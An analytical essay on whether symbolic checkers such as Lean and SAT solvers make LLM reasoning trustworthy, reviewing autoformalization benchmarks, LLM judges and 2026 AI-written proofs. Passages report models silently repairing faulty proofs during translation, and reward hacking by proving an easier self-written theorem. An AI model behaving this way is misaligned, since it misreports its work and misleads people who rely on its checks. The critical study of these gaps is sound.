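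Jana and colleagues deal with this by restricting the tactics. The allowed tactics include one that checks whether two expressions compute to the same thing, a basic simplifier, and one for algebraic identities such as 2x = x + x. A few more handle theorems that differ only in whether they name an auxiliary quantity. Two statements count as different if proving them equivalent requires more than these tactics.

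A restriction like this can reject good translations, as seems to have happened in one of the paper's own examples. In that example, a point with negative coordinates lies 6 units from the x-axis and 15 units from (8, 3), and its distance from the origin is √n. The problem is to show that n is 52. The reference theorem states that n is 52 for every x, y and n that meet the conditions. The base model wrote that n is 52 if some x and y meet them. Gemini found no acceptable proof that the two were equivalent, so the translation failed, even though Jana and colleagues say it "more accurately reflects the intended geometric meaning".

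They blame the failure on the different treatment of x and y, but that difference is logically harmless. The translation does differ from the reference in a minor way, because it limits n to whole numbers while the reference allows any non-negative real number.

ProofBridge's translation of the same problem dropped n, stated that the distance is √52, and passed. The equivalence proof printed in the paper gives the simplifier extra facts, which the stated rules forbid, so the distinction between passing and failing isn't entirely clear. Jana and colleagues call their measure conservative, and 62.70% may well be too low, but only the restriction on tactics rules out false passes, not Lean's check of the equivalence proof.

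### Does the formal proof follow the original?

Semantic correctness concerns only the theorem. A system could translate the theorem faithfully, ignore the accompanying proof, find its own, and still get full marks. That would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it wouldn't help find a mistake in a published proof.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, planted mistakes in proofs to test whether models would preserve them when translating into Lean. In one proof they changed "2²" to "5²" in a step that rewrites 4, and ProofBridge still wrote 2². When they altered a number in a miniF2F proof, ProofBridge kept the altered number in 39.4% of the outputs that clearly showed either the original or the altered number. Google's much larger Gemini-3.1-Pro kept it in only 4.1%. But when the altered numbers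 were in the theorem, ProofBridge kept 78.6% of them.

These models tend to repair a faulty proof silently while translating it. Lean then accepts the repaired version, and the user may wrongly conclude that the original was sound.

Gui and colleagues also had LLMs reword the problems without changing the mathematics. They counted an output as fully correct if Lean accepted it and an LLM judge found that both theorem and proof matched the prose. ProofBridge scored 21.3% on the original miniF2F wording and 17.6% on two of the four rewordings. They ran ProofBridge without retrieval because the released code lacks it, and they gave every system one attempt, so these figures understate what the full system can do. They doubt that retrieval would make ProofBridge more faithful, since it supplies other proofs but no more information about the one being formalized.

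Cabral, Do and colleagues (2026) designed *ProofFlow* to preserve the original argument. It maps the dependencies between steps and formalizes the intermediate steps as separate lemmas. In Gui and colleagues' test, when the justification for a step had been deleted, ProofFlow left the gap visible in 28.6% of clear miniF2F cases, compared with 13.6% for ProofBridge. But it kept altered numbers less often than ProofBridge. *AIProver* (2026) instructs an LLM agent to check the theorem's meaning and the proof's faithfulness separately. For instance, if the source argues by induction, the Lean proof must too.

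### Who checks the translation?

Most of these systems rely on an LLM to judge meaning, and some rely on it heavily. *MathForm* (2026) uses the same judging prompt to filter its training data, reward the model and evaluate the results. If the judge regularly misses some kind of mistake, training can reinforce it and the evaluation will miss it too.

In a workshop paper, *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) propose testing a formal statement by checking what follows from it. "There is a prime above 100" follows at once from the correct theorem about primes, but not from the earlier faulty translation. On their own benchmark, the method caught 89.6% of unfaithful statements, compared with 63.3% for an LLM judge. But it has the same problem as ProofBridge's measure. "There is a prime above 100" is true, so strictly speaking every statement implies it, and the method can tell statements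 apart only because it limits Lean's proof search.

*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on LLM judges. It contains 197 formal statements from 18 real Lean projects, and 110 of the statements are unfaithful to their source. Some errors are subtle. One theorem concerned a sequence of random quantities, each with an expected value of zero given everything known beforehand. The Lean version also required each quantity to be known beforehand. A known quantity with an expected value of zero must be zero, so the Lean theorem applied only to sequences of zeros.

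Such gaps also occur in the newest AI-written mathematics. Qiu and colleagues point out that an OpenAI manuscript requires a certain geometric object to be two-dimensional, but that the accompanying Lean theorem omits this requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation.

The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the statements correctly. That figure partly measures agreement with a related model, because GPT-6 Astra proposed the reference labels and a person reviewed only the cases it was unsure of. With a simple prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol missed about a fifth of the unfaithful statements. A more detailed prompt cut this to about 7%, but more than a quarter of the statements the model then flagged were faithful.

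## Does symbolic checking make AI reasoning trustworthy?

The case for trusting an LLM paired with a symbolic tool seems to rest on four premises. These are reconstructed from the papers and talks of Ganesh and his co-authors, who do not lay out the argument this way.

1. Nobody can rely on an LLM alone to reason correctly.
2. A sound symbolic tool catches the errors that an LLM makes.
3. People can state formally what would count as a correct answer.
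4. Checking an answer is cheap enough to be worth doing.

Premise 1 is the reason anyone would need the tool, and the other three are reasons to expect it to work. "Trust" here concerns only whether the answers are correct. The argument doesn't address whether an AI system has good aims.

### Can an LLM reason on its own?

Some of the best evidence comes from Ganesh's own group, and it is mixed. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind LLMs, can solve 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has three parts. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025.

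They proved that a transformer can do this if it writes out its steps. They did so by working out what the network's weights should be instead of training it. The network guesses a value for a variable, works out what follows, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. It counts how many parts of each clause could still be true. If the count is zero, the clause has failed and the network must undo a guess. If only one part is left, that part has to be true. Attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different places in a text, can check all the clauses at once.

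With p variables, the network needs at most p × 2^(p+1) steps, which is about 42 million for 20 variables, but it needed fewer than 500 on the formulas that Pan and colleagues tried. They built a working version for up to 20 variables, and it gave the right answer on all 102,000 test formulas.

But the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, with a different network for each maximum formula size. It doesn't show that training would find those weights. Training adjusts a network until it does well on its examples, and many sets of weights could do well on ten-variable formulas but fail on larger ones.

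Pan and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary transformers, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, on worked solutions to 500,000 formulas. Some of their test formulas came in nearly identical pairs, one with a solution and one without, so that a model couldn't succeed by picking up statistical hints. The models gave the right verdict at least 99.1% of the time on formulas with as many variables as those in training, even formulas of an unfamiliar kind. Pan and colleagues report that performance "degrades drastically" on formulas with more variables.

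The models' steps were also less reliable than their verdicts. In one case, 99.81% of the verdicts were correct, but only 86.06% of the written solutions followed the procedure correctly throughout. About one solution in seven therefore contained a faulty step, and checking only the verdicts would have missed almost all of these errors.

These were tiny models that had learned a single puzzle, so their trouble with longer formulas doesn't show that a modern LLM would struggle too. Modern LLMs have also done things that are hard to call anything but reasoning. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in complexity theory that had been open since 1979.

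This is awkward for some people who otherwise agree with Ganesh. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, whom *RLSF* quotes, wrote in 2024 that LLMs can't plan by themselves but can suggest plans for sound external verifiers to check, an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that purely neural models have limits that may be impossible to fix, and cite studies from 2025 in which LLMs failed to carry out procedures exactly. The proofs make it much harder to infer from such failures that LLMs can't reason, though they don't directly refute any of these claims.

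Ganesh's argument depends only on the weaker claim that a reader often can't tell a good answer from a bad one by looking at it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) notes that state-of-the-art models still frequently make fluent, confident-sounding errors.

### Which errors does the tool catch?

A solver can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but this doesn't establish whether the premises are true. Suppose a model reasons that the maximum daily dose of a drug is 400 mg, that a patient took 300 mg, and that the patient is therefore within the limit. The reasoning is valid, so a sound solver will certify it even if the real maximum is 200 mg.

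*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a solver to reasoning in ordinary language. The LLM splits each step into the facts it uses, its background assumptions and its conclusion, and a model translates these into the input language of SMT solvers. The solver then checks whether the conclusion follows by testing whether the facts and assumptions contradict its denial. If a step scores badly, the LLM rewrites it. The solver cannot check whether the background assumptions are reasonable, so a separate judge does that.

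On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in English, this reduced the share of Gemini 2.5's steps that the solver couldn't verify from 75.6% to 27.8%. But the share of correct final answers fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.6%. On another test, LogiQA, GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps fell from 46.3% to 16.1%, while its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 54.6%. On a third, ProofWriter, the same model's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 79.9%. Accuracy held steady or improved in most of the comparisons, but a model can produce a larger share of steps that pass the solver and still get fewer answers right.

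A step that fails isn't necessarily bad reasoning, either. As *SymDiag* (2026) points out, the mistake may lie in the translation into logic.

Detecting false facts requires comparing the output with a source of information. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) did this in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, with a system that helps an expert in Germany write damage reports on medical devices. The system checks the expert's input before an LLM drafts the report, then compares the draft with the source material. To test it, they removed some information and planted false values and plausible false statements, then ran each component 100 times.

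| Error | Method of checking | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required information missing from the input | Logical rules | 100% | 0% |
| False dates, numbers, identifiers and similar values | Pattern matching | 83% | 17% |
| False phrases | Semantic rules | 76% | 24% |
| False statements in free text | Similarity of meaning | 72% | 28% |

Logic made no errors in checking whether the required information was present, a task that was already formal. Comparing two serial numbers is just as exact, so the 17% of false values that got through probably reflects the difficulty of extracting the values from the text. Sigloch and Benzmüller could not use logic to check free text, so they measured how closely each sentence resembled the source, but a plausible falsehood can also closely resemble the truth. These figures come from one small model in one field, so 28% can't be taken as a general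 miss rate. Even a system that missed nothing would show only that the report agreed with its sources.

An LLM could also look for the false facts. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* found that models were moderately good at detecting them but had particular trouble locating the exact error and correcting it. Training improved detection of specific error patterns, but the improvement didn't carry over reliably to unfamiliar data.

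Ganesh can reasonably reply that symbolic tools include more than solvers. *RLSF* counts knowledge bases and simulators among them. A program that looked up the drug in a medical database would catch the false maximum dose. But this guarantee differs from a solver's because it depends on people having put the right number in the database. Most of what an LLM might say about the world isn't in any such database.

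### Can people say formally what they want?

*RLSF* is meant for tasks whose final output is in a formal language. Mathematics fits this well, though translating theorems faithfully is difficult. Programs also have formal rules, but these don't determine whether a program does what its user wanted. The paper's experiments used tests because, as it notes, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a C++ program is equivalent to its pseudo-code, even if the pseudo-code is written in formal logic.

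For some kinds of work, nobody knows how to write a specification. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes a similar result from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful.

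A symbolic tool could check that the code in a research paper runs and that the percentages add up, but not that the question was worth asking, because nobody has formally defined that. So the tool is missing just where models are weakest. The two gaps are probably related, since the same article attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is easier to use when a program can check the answers.

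In Ganesh's defense, partial checks are still useful. Checking the medical reports for required information was worthwhile even though they were mostly prose. The danger is that people will treat a check on part of the work as a check on all of it. Belle and Marcus, who strongly support combining neural networks with symbolic tools, warn that this is no "magic solution for trustworthiness". One of their reasons is that formal methods may not capture harms that nobody can quantify.

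Even in mathematics, it matters who writes the specification. In the abstract for the talk *Why AI Needs Formal Mathematics*, Google DeepMind researcher Lockhart (2026) argues that training against an automated judge encourages models to look correct instead of being correct. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. Lockhart says that pairing LLMs with proof assistants such as Lean makes reward hacking "impossible". That seems right if the formal theorem is fixed in advance and Lean has no bugs. But if the model also writes the theorem, it can get credit for proving something easier, which is the gap that ProofBridge's results exposed.

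The same difficulty arises with much more impressive results. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models, not a mechanical check, compared its Lean proof with the printed one. A reader who relies on the printed theorem has to trust that comparison.

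### Is checking affordable?

Checking a proposed solution to a formula takes almost no time, but a proof that no solution exists can be very long. RLSF relies on certificates of polynomial size, meaning their length is at most a fixed power of the problem's length. *RLSF* acknowledges in a footnote that such certificates won't always exist, because the problems some of the symbolic tools address may be NP-hard, but adds that many of the tools work well in practice.

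This is plainly true for compilers, since a list of faulty lines is short. SAT solvers are a harder case. In 2016, Marijn Heule, another leading SAT researcher, proved with Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek that any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue must include a, b and c of the same colour with a² + b² = c². The proof took up about 200 terabytes, several hundred times as much as the proof for R(3,9), but a program still managed to check it. Some problems, though, would need more computing than anyone could buy.

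The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not yet change this in practice. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables.

People's time can matter more than computing power. In a small trial of the medical report system, Sigloch and Benzmüller compared three reports the expert wrote with it and three written without it. The expert spent half as long on writing but twice as long on the final review. Total time fell by 30%, so the system was worth using, but its automatic checks didn't replace careful human review.

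In mathematics, the main effort used to be writing the formal proof, which could take a person far longer than writing the ordinary one. This step has changed the most, because LLMs can now write formal proofs.

### What the 2026 proofs show

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are about how hard it is to compute the permanent of a matrix. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both formulas have many more terms, but the determinant has a well-known shortcut. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, the new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of steps needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the matrix.

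Anthropic's proof came from an internal research version of Claude. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that the model discovered the result, wrote a 70-page paper and produced a formal proof of about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. Lean can check every line, so a sceptic need only read the definitions and the final theorem.

This is a nearly ideal case for Ganesh's proposal. The conjecture is precisely stated, the checker is sound, and the model itself did the tedious work of formalization. Without Lean, a 70-page argument from an LLM would have deserved considerable suspicion until experts had checked it.

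It is less clear whether Lean helped to find the proof. Belle and Marcus could count the result as a success for their side, as they do AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a search for Lean proofs. People who think scaling is enough could reply that a large enough model came up with the idea and Lean only confirmed it. To settle this, someone would have to compare how well the same model does with and without Lean's feedback, both in training and while it works on a problem.

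The proofs fit less well with another of the group's hopes, that symbolic feedback will let small models do the work of large ones. The successes *RLSF* reports for small models are on narrow tasks like the Game of 24. The VP ≠ VNP proofs came from general-purpose models at two of the best-funded AI companies, not from small models specialised in proving theorems. A company that needs to translate pseudo-code into C++ ten million times may well still prefer a small, cheap model and a compiler. But for hard mathematics, the evidence so far suggests that a checker makes large models more useful, not that it removes the need for them.

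Jana and Ganesh presented detailed symbolic feedback as an alternative to building ever larger models, but the big companies have combined very large models with rewards that a program can check.
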